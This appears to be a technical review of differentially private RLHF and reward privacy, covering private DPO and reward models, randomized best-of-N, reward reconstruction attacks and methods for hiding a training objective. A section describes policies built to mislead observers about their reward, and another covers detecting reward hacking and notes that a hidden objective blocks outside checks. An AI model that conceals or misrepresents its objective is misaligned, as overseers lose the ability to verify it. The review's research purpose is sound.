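GPT-4.1 also compared the answers that the three small models wrote after training at ε = 0.5. The ranges below show how often it preferred the PrivDPO model's answer.

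| Benchmark | Against uncorrected flips | Against DPO without privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH (dialogue) | 58–70% | 40–49% |
| TL;DR (summaries) | 59–79% | 43–49% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 56–67% | 49–50% |

At ε = 0.5, someone who starts with even odds on a label can become at most 62% sure of it, even if they have the final model and all the intermediate versions. They can still learn the preferences that raters share, because the model was successfully trained on them. A rater who contributed 100 labels has a combined privacy budget of ε = 50, which is too large to protect them.

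### A private reward model with public answers

Cho and Sun use the whole privacy budget on the reward model and leave the language model unchanged. Their reward model takes a fixed vector of d features from an existing language model and learns only one weight for each feature. The gradient for a comparison is the difference between the two answers' feature vectors, multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. If every feature vector has norm at most L, every gradient has norm at most 2L, so setting the clipping threshold C to 2L makes clipping unnecessary. The noise also affects only d weights instead of billions.

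In best-of-N selection, the reference model then writes N answers to a user's prompt, and the service shows the one with the highest private reward. The comparisons affect this process only through the reward model's d weights, which DP-SGD has already protected. The guarantee therefore holds for any number of user questions, even if the company publishes the weights. It covers the prompt and answers in each comparison record as well as the label, though only one record at a time.

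The analysis assumes that rewards depend linearly on the features. It measures how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one, counting both reward and a penalty for departing from the reference model. A parameter η sets how far the policy may depart. Apart from constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{\eta d}{n} + \frac{\eta d}{n^2\varepsilon^2}$$

The first term comes from having only n comparisons and would be there without privacy. The second comes from the privacy requirement and is smaller than the first once n exceeds 1/ε², which is only 100 comparisons at ε = 0.1.

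Cho and Sun also prove a lower bound for any private method. For a fixed η, the bound is on the order of d/n or a privacy term, whichever is larger. The privacy term is d/(n²ε²) if n is above d/ε, and 1/(nε) if n is smaller.

The two bounds match when n is above 1/ε², where privacy no longer affects the rate, and when n is between d/ε and 1/ε², where privacy is the main source of error. The second range exists only when d is below 1/ε, which means fewer than ten features at ε = 0.1. For a reward model with hundreds of features, the theory shows that privacy doesn't change the rate, but it doesn't give the number of extra comparisons that privacy requires. The omitted constants depend on how much the answers vary in each feature, and they get worse as the number of features grows.

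In simulations with seven features, 1,000 comparisons and ε = 1, Cho and Sun compared their method with two others that add noise while training the policy. With η at 0.5, which keeps the policy close to the reference model, their method lost 43% of the possible improvement. Private DPO lost 480%, and a method that split the data between a private reward model and a private policy lost 106%. Losses above 100% mean that these two methods produced policies worse than the reference model they started from.

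The advantage was smaller when the policy could move further. At η = 1 with 1,000 comparisons, private DPO did equally well. At η = 2 with only 100 comparisons, it did better, because errors in the estimated reward had a larger effect on the policy.

They also trained on 32,000 comparisons from Anthropic-HH and tested on another 8,000, using Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google model. The table shows how often each method scored the preferred answer higher.

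| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private DPO | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Private reward model and private policy | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |
| Private reward model only | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |

These figures don't establish that users would get better answers. The last row uses the reward model's own scores, while the other rows use the total log-probability the policy gives to each answer. Total log-probability falls with every added word, so it favours short answers regardless of what the training achieved. The reward model's accuracy rose by less than 1 point when the budget quadrupled, which suggests its fixed features limited it more than the noise did.

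In one example, a user asks for the phone number of a company's chief executive, and the raters' preferred reply withholds it. The selected answer was an invented number when there were 2 or 4 candidates, and a refusal when there were 8, 16 or 32. The reward model can only choose among answers that the reference model writes, so this approach is unlikely to teach a model to do anything it rarely does already.

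### Protecting everything a rater said

*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) shows why randomized response works badly when each rater gives many labels, as raters usually do. A rater's total privacy budget ε is split across their m labels, so each label gets only ε/m. In the paper's test on summaries of Reddit posts, 1,800 raters gave 50 labels each, with ε = 3. Each label then has a budget of 0.06 and a 48.5% chance of being flipped. The 90,000 labels are worth about 80 labels without flips.

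Collecting more labels from each rater makes this worse. Doubling the labels per rater halves the privacy budget for each label, which quadruples the number of labels needed but only doubles the number available. Zhang and colleagues' error bound for this method therefore grows with √m. The trainer would do much better to keep one randomly chosen label per rater and discard the other 49. At ε = 3, the trainer would flip only 4.7% of those 1,800 labels, and they would be as informative as nearly 1,500 unflipped labels.

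Zhang and colleagues' own method, AUP-RLHF, uses all the labels but treats each rater as one record. It fits a reward model with a variant of DP-SGD:

1. For each rater in a batch, it averages the gradients from all of that rater's labels. If raters share one objective, these averages become more alike as m grows, and typically differ by about 1/√m.
2. A private test checks whether most pairs of averages lie within a small distance τ of each other. If they don't, training stops.
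3. It drops a rater whose average lies within 2τ of fewer than half of the batch. It keeps a rater who is that close to at least two thirds of the batch, and decides at random in between.
4. It averages the remaining gradients and adds noise in proportion to τ.

Ordinary DP-SGD adds noise in proportion to a fixed clipping length, however similar the raters are. In AUP-RLHF, τ shrinks as each rater contributes more labels, so the error bound falls instead of rising. The bound is of order d^1.5/(√m nε), where n is the number of raters and m is the number of labels from each. This is still d times the privacy term in the lower bound that Zhang and colleagues prove for any method.

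With 50 labels per rater and ε = 3, the noise in training was 0.46 for the method that measures how similar raters are, compared with 1.18 for a simpler version of DP-SGD that also protects whole raters. At ε = 1, where protection was strongest, this advantage disappeared, with noise of 2.43 and 2.40 respectively.

At ε = 3, summaries from every private method won less than half of their comparisons, judged by GPT-4, against summaries from the model before preference training. At ε = 8, AUP-RLHF with the Gemma-2-2B model won 63% of comparisons, up from 39%. But ε = 8 is a very weak privacy guarantee. An observer who starts with even odds between two versions of a rater's labels could become 99.97% sure which is true. Useful training under a strong guarantee that covers all of a rater's labels probably needs many more than 1,800 raters.

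The privacy budget covers all five passes that Zhang and colleagues made over the data. The guarantee protects only the labels, because the prompts and answers are treated as public. As with PrivDPO, anyone who studies the final model can still learn what raters have in common.

### Noise in the choice of answer

A company may already have a reward model that it trained without privacy. Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, protect the people behind such a model by randomizing best-of-N selection. Their method PrivBoN adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each candidate's score and picks the highest total. This gives the same result as picking candidate y with probability proportional to

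$$e^{r(y)/\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{2\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

where r is the score and Δ is the most that one person's data can change any score. If Δ is 0.1 and ε is 1, then σ is 0.2. Of two candidates with scores of 0.8 and 0.6, the service picks the first 73% of the time.

Some randomness can improve the answers, because the highest of many scores is often one that the reward model has overestimated. Jain and colleagues calculate that the noise needed for privacy is no more than the ideal amount if ε is at least

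$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{2\Delta\sqrt{C}}{e_{RM}}$$

Here e_RM is the typical error of the reward model's scores, and C is larger when good answers are rare in the base model's output. With Δ = 0.1, C = 2 and an error of 0.35, the threshold is about 0.8. For any budget above that, privacy has no added downside, because the designer would want at least as much noise as it requires anyway.

By this measure, privacy requires a greater sacrifice when the reward model is accurate. If the error falls to 0.1, the threshold rises to 2.8. Since C is usually unknown, a designer can't check whether a privacy budget is above the threshold. The guarantee on answer quality may also require an impractical number of candidates, more than 10,000 in one of Jain and colleagues' examples. They propose a second method, PrivITP, which accepts or rejects candidates one at a time using noisy scores and a noisy threshold.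 It doesn't need as many candidates, and its privacy loss doesn't depend on their number.

PrivBoN's privacy budget covers only one response. If a thousand responses each have ε = 0.8, simple addition gives a total of 800. When the noise is instead added during the reward model's training, the privacy loss doesn't grow with the number of responses, so this approach suits a busy public service much better. PrivBoN also needs a known limit Δ, which is hard to prove for a large neural network. Because PrivBoN adds noise only after scoring, someone who obtains the reward model can learn as much from it as they could without PrivBoN. The base model's weights, however, contain nothing from the comparisons.

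With a large number of candidates, PrivBoN's choices follow the same distribution as a policy trained to maximize reward minus σ times its KL divergence from the base model, which is the distance RLHF usually penalizes. If training finds the exact optimum, each sampled answer is therefore differentially private with ε = 2Δ/σ, because the randomness of sampling provides the privacy without any added noise. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF*, a 2025 paper by Yizhou Zhang, Panaganti and colleagues that Jiang and colleagues cite, makes the general claim in its title.

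This argument protects samples, not the policy they come from. For the exact optimum, the policy's probabilities and the base model's probabilities together reveal the reward gap between any two answers:

$$r(A) - r(B) = \sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)} - \log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_0(B)}\right)$$

A company that publishes the weights, or lets users see the probability of each word, reveals this information without noise. Even if users see only the answers, the total privacy loss grows with each one. Training only approximates the optimum, so the formula for ε doesn't automatically apply to a trained model.

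### Tastes that few raters share

Random flips shrink every preference by the same factor, but small groups are affected more because they provide fewer labels. In the earlier example, an observer needed 15 comparisons to detect a 70% preference without noise, and 77 at ε = 1. A preference of that strength that appears in only 50 comparisons would be detectable in the original labels but often not in the flipped ones. Central noise has a similar effect because its size doesn't depend on the size of the group.

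AUP-RLHF can exclude a minority of raters altogether. Suppose 10% of raters disagree with the rest so strongly that their average gradients are more than 2τ from everyone else's, while raters within each group are close together. Then 82% of pairs are close, just above the 80% the private test requires, so training usually continues. But each minority rater is close to only 10% of the batch, so step 3 drops them all. If the minority is 30% of raters, only 58% of pairs are close, and training stops.

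Zhang and colleagues assume that all raters share one objective, so outliers arise only from chance in sampling. If raters' objectives differ, collecting more labels per rater makes an outlier's exclusion more likely, because the threshold τ shrinks and smaller disagreements exceed it. Cho and Sun mention mixed preferences as future work.

How much this matters in practice is unclear. The results above are averages over test comparisons, so a method could ignore a tenth of the raters with little effect on the score. A reward model trained without privacy also favours the majority if it fits a single objective to all raters. To measure the effect of noise, researchers would have to compare private and non-private training separately for each group of raters.

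### Attacks on preference labels

Jiang and colleagues tested whether training made the labels easier to guess. Their attacker sees a prompt and two answers, and uses the trained model's scores to guess which answer the rater preferred. Many correct guesses could come from knowing what people generally like, so the researchers measured how much training improved the guesses on training pairs and subtracted the improvement on test pairs. The difference, in percentage points, indicates how much the model memorized individual labels.

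| Training | ε | Anthropic-HH | TL;DR | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | unlimited | 9.76 | 7.36 | 9.58 |
| PrivDPO | 1 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 1.02 |
| PrivDPO | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

Ordinary DPO clearly memorized labels, while PrivDPO hardly did. But the attack, which Jiang and colleagues call a sanity check, is too weak to verify the privacy guarantee. At ε = 0.5, differential privacy allows an attacker an advantage of up to 12 points when the two labels are otherwise equally likely, and the attack gained less than 10 points even against ordinary DPO, which has no guarantee. A faulty version of PrivDPO that leaked more than its budget allows might therefore pass this test.

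In a stricter test, based on the approach of Steinke and colleagues, the tester would assign some labels by coin toss before training, then try to recover them from intermediate versions of the model. Knowing people's general preferences wouldn't help the tester guess those labels, so any success beyond chance would have to come from a leak.

Attackers can also target a service that shows only the selected answers. Jain and colleagues describe an attacker who suspects that a particular comparison was in the reward model's training data. The attacker writes prompts that lead the base model to produce answers like the two in that comparison, submits each prompt many times, and records how often the service returns each kind of answer. Ordinary best-of-N always picks the highest-scoring answer, so even a small shift in the scores can change these frequencies. A private reward model limits what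 this attack can reveal no matter how often the attacker queries the service, while PrivBoN limits it only for a given number of responses.

None of these guarantees covers information the model had before private training began. Jiang and colleagues caution that their starting models may already have been trained on some of these public preference datasets. If so, the weights could already encode the labels, and adding noise during later training would not remove them.

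## Whether the objective itself can be hidden

Private preference training hides what each rater said while learning the preferences they share. A trainer who also wants to hide that shared objective has to accept a worse policy, because a policy that does well under an objective is evidence of that objective.

### Two valleys

Suppose a park's elephants live in either the east valley or the west valley, with even odds, and a patrol earns a reward of 1 for each day it spends in the right valley and nothing for a day in the other. If training picks the right valley with probability p, a poacher who sees the policy and guesses the valley it favours is also right with probability p. Training therefore can't succeed more often than the best-placed observer can guess where the elephants live.

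The same limit follows from a privacy guarantee. Suppose a training procedure ensures that no policy is more than e^(ε_θ) times as likely under one objective as under the other, where ε_θ is a budget for the objective as a whole. The patrol then faces the same limit as the shop that had to suggest tea or coffee:

$$p \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon_\theta}}{1+e^{\varepsilon_\theta}}$$

To limit the poacher to 60% accuracy, ε_θ must be at most 0.41, and the patrol then goes to the wrong valley at least 40% of the time. For the patrol to go to the right valley 95% of the time, ε_θ must be about 3.

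The trainer could instead send the patrol to the right valley on 60% of days, chosen at random. The average reward is the same, but this hides much less. A poacher who counts visits for 65 days can name the right valley with 95% confidence, and one who can read the policy's probabilities knows it immediately. Alternatively, the trainer could toss one weighted coin before the season and send the patrol to the same valley every day. The poacher's confidence then stays at 60% however long they watch, but there is a 40% chance that nobody guards the elephants all season.

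A good policy reveals more when there are more candidates. Suppose the elephants are equally likely to be in any of 1,024 areas, so that naming the area takes 10 bits. If training finds the right area 90% of the time, the policy must carry at least 8.5 bits of information about the area. This follows from Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to mutual information.

Ordinary differential privacy limits ε_θ only through group privacy. If the patrol learns from n labels and the two objectives disagree on all of them, ε_θ can be as large as nε, so ε has to shrink in proportion to 1/n to give the same guarantee. With 10,000 labels, ε has to be about 0.00004 to keep ε_θ at or below 0.41. If the objectives disagree on only 100 of those labels, an ε of 0.004 is enough.

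Flipping each label independently at random hides the objective at a larger privacy budget. If raters are consistent and the objectives disagree on every label, then at ε = 0.005 an observer who sees 10,000 noisy labels can identify the objective at most 60% of the time. The budget needed to maintain that limit shrinks only as 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. But the learner uses the same noisy labels, so it can't find the right valley more than 60% of the time either.

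### What good behaviour leaves open

The argument applies only to the parts of an objective that change which policies are good. The best patrol is the same whether the elephants are in the east valley for its water or its grass, so studying the patrol won't reveal why they are there.

Chirra and colleagues grade reconstructed rewards by how well they match the true reward's ranking of policies. The best rank all policies in the same order as the true reward. Weaker ones share only its set of best policies, and the poorest do neither. The distinction matters because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

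Suppose a day's patrol is worth 10 in one valley, 5 in a second and 1 in a third. The best policy is always to patrol the first valley. Someone who sees this policy can tell which valley is worth most, but not whether the others are worth 9 or nothing.

Making the patrol more random can reveal more about its objective. An earlier method called MEIR picks the most random policy that still earns a chosen minimum reward. In this example, the most random policy that earns an average of 7.8 visits the three valleys 65%, 24% and 11% of the time. These probabilities are proportional to e^(λr), where r is the valley's value and λ is 0.2. By taking their logarithms, an observer can work out that the difference in value between the first two valleys is 1.25 times the difference between the last two, which matches the true differences of 5 and 4.

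Chirra and colleagues prove more generally that if an observer knows exactly how often a MEIR agent visits each state and takes each action, the standard reconstruction method recovers a reward that ranks all policies correctly. This holds for any minimum reward above what a completely random policy would earn. In their experiments, a new policy optimized for a reward reconstructed from ten demonstrations earned almost the maximum true reward, even when the agent's own minimum was very low.

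If the rewards include a detail of the objective, the trained system may learn it even when good behaviour doesn't reveal it. To keep the detail from the system, the reward source has to leave it out of the rewards, for instance by rounding them with a fixed rule.

### Treating the reward function as one record

Most private algorithms protect single rewards or single users. Wang and Hegde (2019), in *Privacy-preserving Q-Learning with Functional Noise in Continuous Spaces*, instead treat the entire reward function as the protected record. Two reward functions are neighbours if they differ by at most 1 at every point:

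$$\max_{s,a} |r(s,a) - r'(s,a)| \le 1$$

The rewards for all states and actions may change at once, as long as none changes by more than 1.

The method modifies Q-learning, the value-estimating approach behind DQN. States here are numbers between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many of them. Separate noise for each state would fail because someone could look up thousands of nearby states and average the noise away. Wang and Hegde add a random curve instead:

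1. For each action, the agent draws a random curve over all the states. Nearby points on the curve have similar heights, so averaging over them doesn't remove the noise. The software only calculates the curve at states the agent visits.
2. In each state, the agent adds the curve's height to its estimate of each action's value, and takes the action with the highest total.
3. It receives the true reward and adjusts its estimates, using the noisy values of the next state.
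4. It repeats this, and replaces the curves at intervals.

The noise needs a standard deviation of at least

$$\sigma = \frac{C}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{2T}{B}\ln\left(e+\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}\right)}$$

where T is the number of steps, B is the number of steps per update, and C depends on the network and the learning rate. Four times as many updates therefore require about twice as much noise. The guarantee also allows a small extra chance of failure, in case a curve reaches an unusually extreme height.

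The protection depends on the scale of the rewards. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, any two reward functions are neighbours, so ε covers the whole objective and the limit from the two valleys applies. At ε = 0.5 and a negligible δ, the agent can then succeed at most 62% of the time when two objectives require opposite behaviour. If rewards range from 0 to 100, opposite objectives can be 100 apart, and the combined budget of 0.5 × 100 = 50 is too large to stop an observer from telling them apart. The agent can then perform well, but the guarantee hides only small details of its rewards.

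The guarantee covers the value function that the agent releases. The learner still receives the true rewards in step 3, so the noise doesn't hide them from an agent that does its own learning. The guarantee also doesn't cover the states and actions. According to the review summary on the NeurIPS page for *Privacy-Preserving Q-Learning with Functional Noise in Continuous Spaces* (2019), earlier work used a stricter definition that covered both.

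### Reconstruction on a frozen lake

*How Private Is Your RL Policy?* (Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues, 2021) tested whether private training stops an observer from reconstructing the reward function. It used 24 versions of FrozenLake, a simple game in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. Half of the grids had 5 × 5 squares and half had 10 × 10. Some squares gave a high reward, and others were holes that sent the agent back to the start. The agent could move in four directions, but it sometimes slipped.

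They trained agents with eight private algorithms:

- Value iteration, which calculates the value of each square from the values of the squares around it, with noise in every update.
- Four versions of DQN, three with noise in the gradients and one with Wang and Hegde's random curves.
- Three versions of PPO with noisy gradients in the network that chooses actions.

Prakash and colleagues ran each algorithm at nine settings of ε: 0.1, 0.105, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and unlimited. They repeated every combination ten times, which took three weeks of computing.

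The simulated attacker knew the rules of the grid and the trained policy. It used linear programming, a standard way to optimize under constraints, to find a reward function that made the policy better than the alternatives by a large margin. Many reward functions do this, so the attacker favored the one with the smallest total size. Prakash and colleagues compared the recovered reward function with the true one using three distances between the normalized rewards and a count of the squares where the sign was wrong.

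Reconstruction error showed no trend with ε for any algorithm or grid size. The reconstructions were about as close to the true rewards at ε = 0.1 as with no privacy protection. Some maps of the reconstructed rewards clearly showed a wall of obstacles or blocks of valuable squares. Others marked dead ends as valuable, or got the middle of the grid wrong because the agent kept to the edges. DQN policies hid the rewards best, and value iteration policies hid them worst.

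Prakash and colleagues conclude that these algorithms offer considerably less privacy than protecting a reward function requires. Theory gives some reason to expect this. The algorithms' guarantee compares only reward functions that differ by at most 1, measured as a straight-line distance over all squares, and two maps with holes and prizes in different places can differ by much more.

But the flat results are weak evidence, because the test may be unable to detect privacy. For DQN and PPO with noisy gradients, the standard deviation of the noise was 1 at ε = 10, 150 at ε = 0.105 and 94,229 at ε = 0.1. The last jump is so large because 0.1 was about the lowest privacy budget their software could calculate. With that much noise, a policy should contain almost no information about the map, and the reconstruction should be much worse than without noise. Since it wasn't, either the distances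 can't distinguish an informative policy from an uninformative one, or the noise hardly affected the policy.

We can't tell from performance which is true. Prakash and colleagues describe the returns of nearly all the algorithms as comparable, and only the random curves did significantly worse. But on a grid of 25 squares, a policy may do reasonably well even if it has learned very little.

The repeated runs raise a further doubt, because the variance of the reconstructed reward across runs was only about 10⁻¹⁹ in two examples at ε = 0.5. In one of these examples, the noise in value iteration had a standard deviation of 83, so different runs should have produced different policies and reconstructions. Prakash and colleagues fixed the random seed, which might have made the runs identical. The linear program might also have returned nearly the same answer whatever the policy was.

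The stated privacy budgets may be too low for value iteration as well. Under the standard formula for Gaussian noise, the amount added at ε = 1 seems to cover a few dozen updates, but the algorithm could make up to 10,000.

Reconstructing rewards from a completely random policy would have provided the missing comparison. The measure would have been useless if the error had been the same as for a trained policy, but if the error had been clearly larger, the flat line would be strong evidence that private training left the objective exposed.

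### Policies that mislead an observer

An agent can also lead observers to the wrong conclusion. Chirra and colleagues' method, Max Misinformation, gives the agent a second reward r⁻, called an anti-reward, for behaving unlike the best policy. The agent collects as much of it as possible while still earning a minimum amount of true reward:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r^-] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] \ge E_{\min}$$

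This is equivalent to maximizing λr + r⁻ for a suitable weight λ. The algorithm raises λ if the agent earns less true reward than required and lowers it if the agent earns more.

There are two kinds of anti-reward. The first gives the agent more for actions that the best policy rarely takes. Its formula is −log π*(a|s), where π* is the best policy, so an action that π* takes with a probability of 90% gets 0.1, and one with a probability of 1% gets 4.6. The second rewards the agent for visiting states that the best policy avoids.

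Suppose the patrol in the three-valley example must again earn an average of 7.8. A deceptive patrol could visit the first valley 76% of the time and the third 24%, and never enter the second. An observer who assumes that visits reflect value would rank the third valley above the second.

But the first valley would still stand out. If the patrol visited the third valley as often as the first, its average reward would fall from 10 to 5.5. With the second valley as the decoy, the average would be 7.5. Hiding the most important fact about the objective therefore gives up much of the reward, unless a decoy is nearly as valuable.

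Chirra and colleagues tested the method on FrozenLake, randomly generated problems, a grid with four rooms, and a computer network that switches between configurations to resist attacks. The method hid the reward much better than MEIR did. The table gives the correlation between the true and reconstructed rewards for this method and for Wang and Hegde's random curves. A lower correlation means the reward is better hidden.

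| Problem | Random curves | Anti-reward for rare actions | Anti-reward for avoided states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random problems | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Four rooms | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| FrozenLake | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.34 |

The anti-reward for rare actions beat the random curves by only 0.01 to 0.06, and the other anti-reward did worse than the random curves in all three problems. The main advantage of deception is that the designer can set the minimum reward directly. With random curves, performance varied so much between runs at the same noise level that a designer would have to find a suitable setting by trial and error.

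Chirra and colleagues also tried two observers who knew about the deception. Both grouped the places the agent visited into clusters, then one reconstructed the reward from a random cluster and the other from the most visited one. Neither did better than an ordinary observer, but both strategies were simple and neither made full use of the method's rules. An observer who knows the minimum reward can rule out every objective under which the observed policy would earn less than that. An observer who knows the whole algorithm can run it on each candidate objective and check which resulting policy matches the observed one.

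Deception doesn't hide the objective from the trained system, because the algorithm first works out the best policy for the true reward and then departs from it. The planner therefore needs accurate knowledge of the objective. A designer could do this planning separately and train an agent only on the combined reward, but the agent's policy would still have to earn the minimum reward under the true objective, so it would still contain evidence of that objective.

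### Rewards recovered from language models

As with MEIR, the probabilities of a model trained with RLHF reveal the sizes of reward differences if an observer can compare them with the original model's. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses this to reconstruct rewards from samples of a model's answers before and after RLHF, without needing the reward model, the training records or the probability of each answer.

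For each prompt, a second neural network receives one answer from the trained model mixed with several from the original model. It scores each answer and learns to pick out the one from the trained model. To do this well, it has to give high scores to answers that training made more likely. If training quadrupled one answer's probability and left another's unchanged, the first should score 1.4 higher, the natural logarithm of 4. This gap equals the difference between the two answers' rewards divided by the strength of RLHF's penalty for moving away from the original model.

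The reconstructed scores correlated with the true reward model's scores at 0.89 or higher in every configuration. New models that Beigi and colleagues trained on the reconstructed rewards won between 48% and 52% of comparisons with the original RLHF models, so the reconstruction captured most of what determined the models' behaviour. It doesn't identify the exact reward function, because several reward functions can lead to the same policy.

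This is better evidence than the FrozenLake experiment that a trained policy exposes its objective, because the reconstructions passed two separate checks. However, Beigi and colleagues didn't test models trained under differential privacy. If a differentially private reward model shaped the policy, reconstruction would recover something close to that reward model. The raters would still be protected, but the attack would expose the preferences they share. A company could make the attack harder by withholding the original model, which the method has to sample from.

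Beigi and colleagues developed the method to detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward model. They split the reconstructed reward into readable features and look for those that are unusually strong in known examples of hacking. In their tests, more than 90% of the outputs the method flagged were reward hacking. A developer who managed to hide a model's objective from outsiders would also prevent them from checking it this way.

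Other recent methods produce rewards that people can read. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write candidate reward functions as code and improve them over many rounds, until they explain an expert's behaviour. The method learned accurate rewards for simulated robots, grid-world instructions and tasks on Android phones. An attacker using it would be much more capable than one using a linear program that needs a complete description of a small grid.

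A reward source may also reveal its objective through example answers, without issuing any rewards. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) recovers a reward from examples of good answers alone. The method trains a simple classifier on a small set of features to distinguish the examples from a model's own answers, then uses the classifier's output as the reward. Training on this reward improved language models. Adding noise to later rewards would therefore do little to hide an objective that the example answers already reveal.

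### Secrets about a whole dataset

Some secrets concern a whole dataset but are not the objective. A company might want to hide how many of its raters work night shifts, or a hospital what share of its patients have a certain disease. Differential privacy for single records doesn't protect such figures. Group privacy does, but over a whole dataset it requires so much noise that the result is usually useless.

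Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2021), in *Attribute Privacy*, define a guarantee for these cases. The data owner lists the secrets to protect, the pairs of secrets that an observer must not be able to tell apart, and the distributions that could have produced the data. For every such pair sᵢ and sⱼ, every distribution θ and every set T of outputs, the procedure M must satisfy

$$P[M(X) \in T \mid s_i, \theta] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(X) \in T \mid s_j, \theta] + \delta$$

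Attribute privacy has two versions. Dataset attribute privacy protects a fact about the records the owner holds, such as the share of a hospital's patients who have a disease. Distributional attribute privacy protects the process that generated the records, such as the kind of customer a company targets.

*Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (Chen and Ohrimenko, 2023) uses a simpler definition, distribution privacy. The owner lists pairs of distributions, and for each pair, no output may be much more likely under one distribution than under the other. If the two distributions are those of the labels that two objectives would produce, this is the condition that limited the patrol in the two valleys. Distribution privacy can therefore express the aim of hiding an objective, but it can't eliminate the loss in performance.

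Hiding a secret works better when the secret has little to do with the task. Zhang and colleagues give an example with four people and two yes-or-no attributes. The data owner wants to publish how many people have the first attribute and hide how many have the second. The amount of noise the owner needs depends on how closely the attributes may be related.

| Chance of having the first attribute, with or without the second | Width of the noise |
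|---|---|
| Between 40% and 60% | 1/ε |
| Between 30% and 70% | 2/ε |
| Anything from 0% to 100% | 4/ε |

The noise in the last row is the same as under group privacy. Publishing the first count reveals as much as publishing the second if one attribute can completely determine the other, but the owner could publish the exact count if the two were independent.

A second method uses Gaussian noise and takes advantage of the randomness already in the data. Let Δ be the largest difference a secret makes to the expected result, and V the smallest variance the result would have anyway if the secret were known. The variance of the added noise is then

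$$\sigma^2 = \frac{2\ln(1.25/\delta)\,\Delta^2}{\varepsilon^2} - V$$

or zero if this is negative.

Suppose a company publishes the share of 10,000 answers that its raters approved, with privacy parameters ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵. It wants to hide whether night staff did 30% or 60% of the rating, and night staff approve answers 1 percentage point less often than day staff. The secret changes the expected share by 0.3 points, so the company has to add noise with a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. To hide whether its standard is strict (50% approval) or lenient (80%), it would need a standard deviation of about 290 points. That much noise would make the published share meaningless, because the share measures the secret itself.

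When a network of relationships between attributes is known, a third method adds noise only to results that depend on attributes closely related to the secret. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a school can publish how many students are taller than 5 feet 6 inches without noise while hiding the distribution of family incomes. This works if gender, the only link between income and height in their model, is related to income weakly enough to fit within the privacy budget. If the school limits the count to students who also have high test scores, it has to add noise, because scores are closely tied to income.

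Chen and Ohrimenko tested distribution privacy on US census records. They published five statistics on samples of 100 people: average age, average years of education, average weekly working hours, the number of women, and the number of people who had never married. The secret was whether 45% or 55% of the sample earned over $50,000. At ε = 1, their basic Gaussian method had a total error of 35, compared with 1,540 for group privacy. A version that accounted for natural variation and added noise only in the direction in which income shifts the statistics reduced the error to 13.

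Without protection, an attacker who had studied similar samples could identify the secret share 75% of the time. At ε = 0.1, the methods reduced this to nearly 50%, which is no better than guessing. However, the two versions already had errors of 177 and 70 at ε = 0.2, and halving ε roughly doubles the error. At ε = 0.1, the error would exceed the largest possible count, making the statistics useless. Income is related to all of the statistics, and even a difference of 10 percentage points was hard to hide. Larger differences need proportionally more noise.

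These methods also require the owner to know how the published result is distributed for each possible value of the secret. The owner can work this out for an average or a count, but no comparable description exists for the weights of a large language model. A trainer who wants to hide the mix of raters can more easily fix the number of comparisons from each group in advance. If every training set contains the same number of comparisons from day staff and night staff, the labels don't depend on how many people the company employs on each shift.
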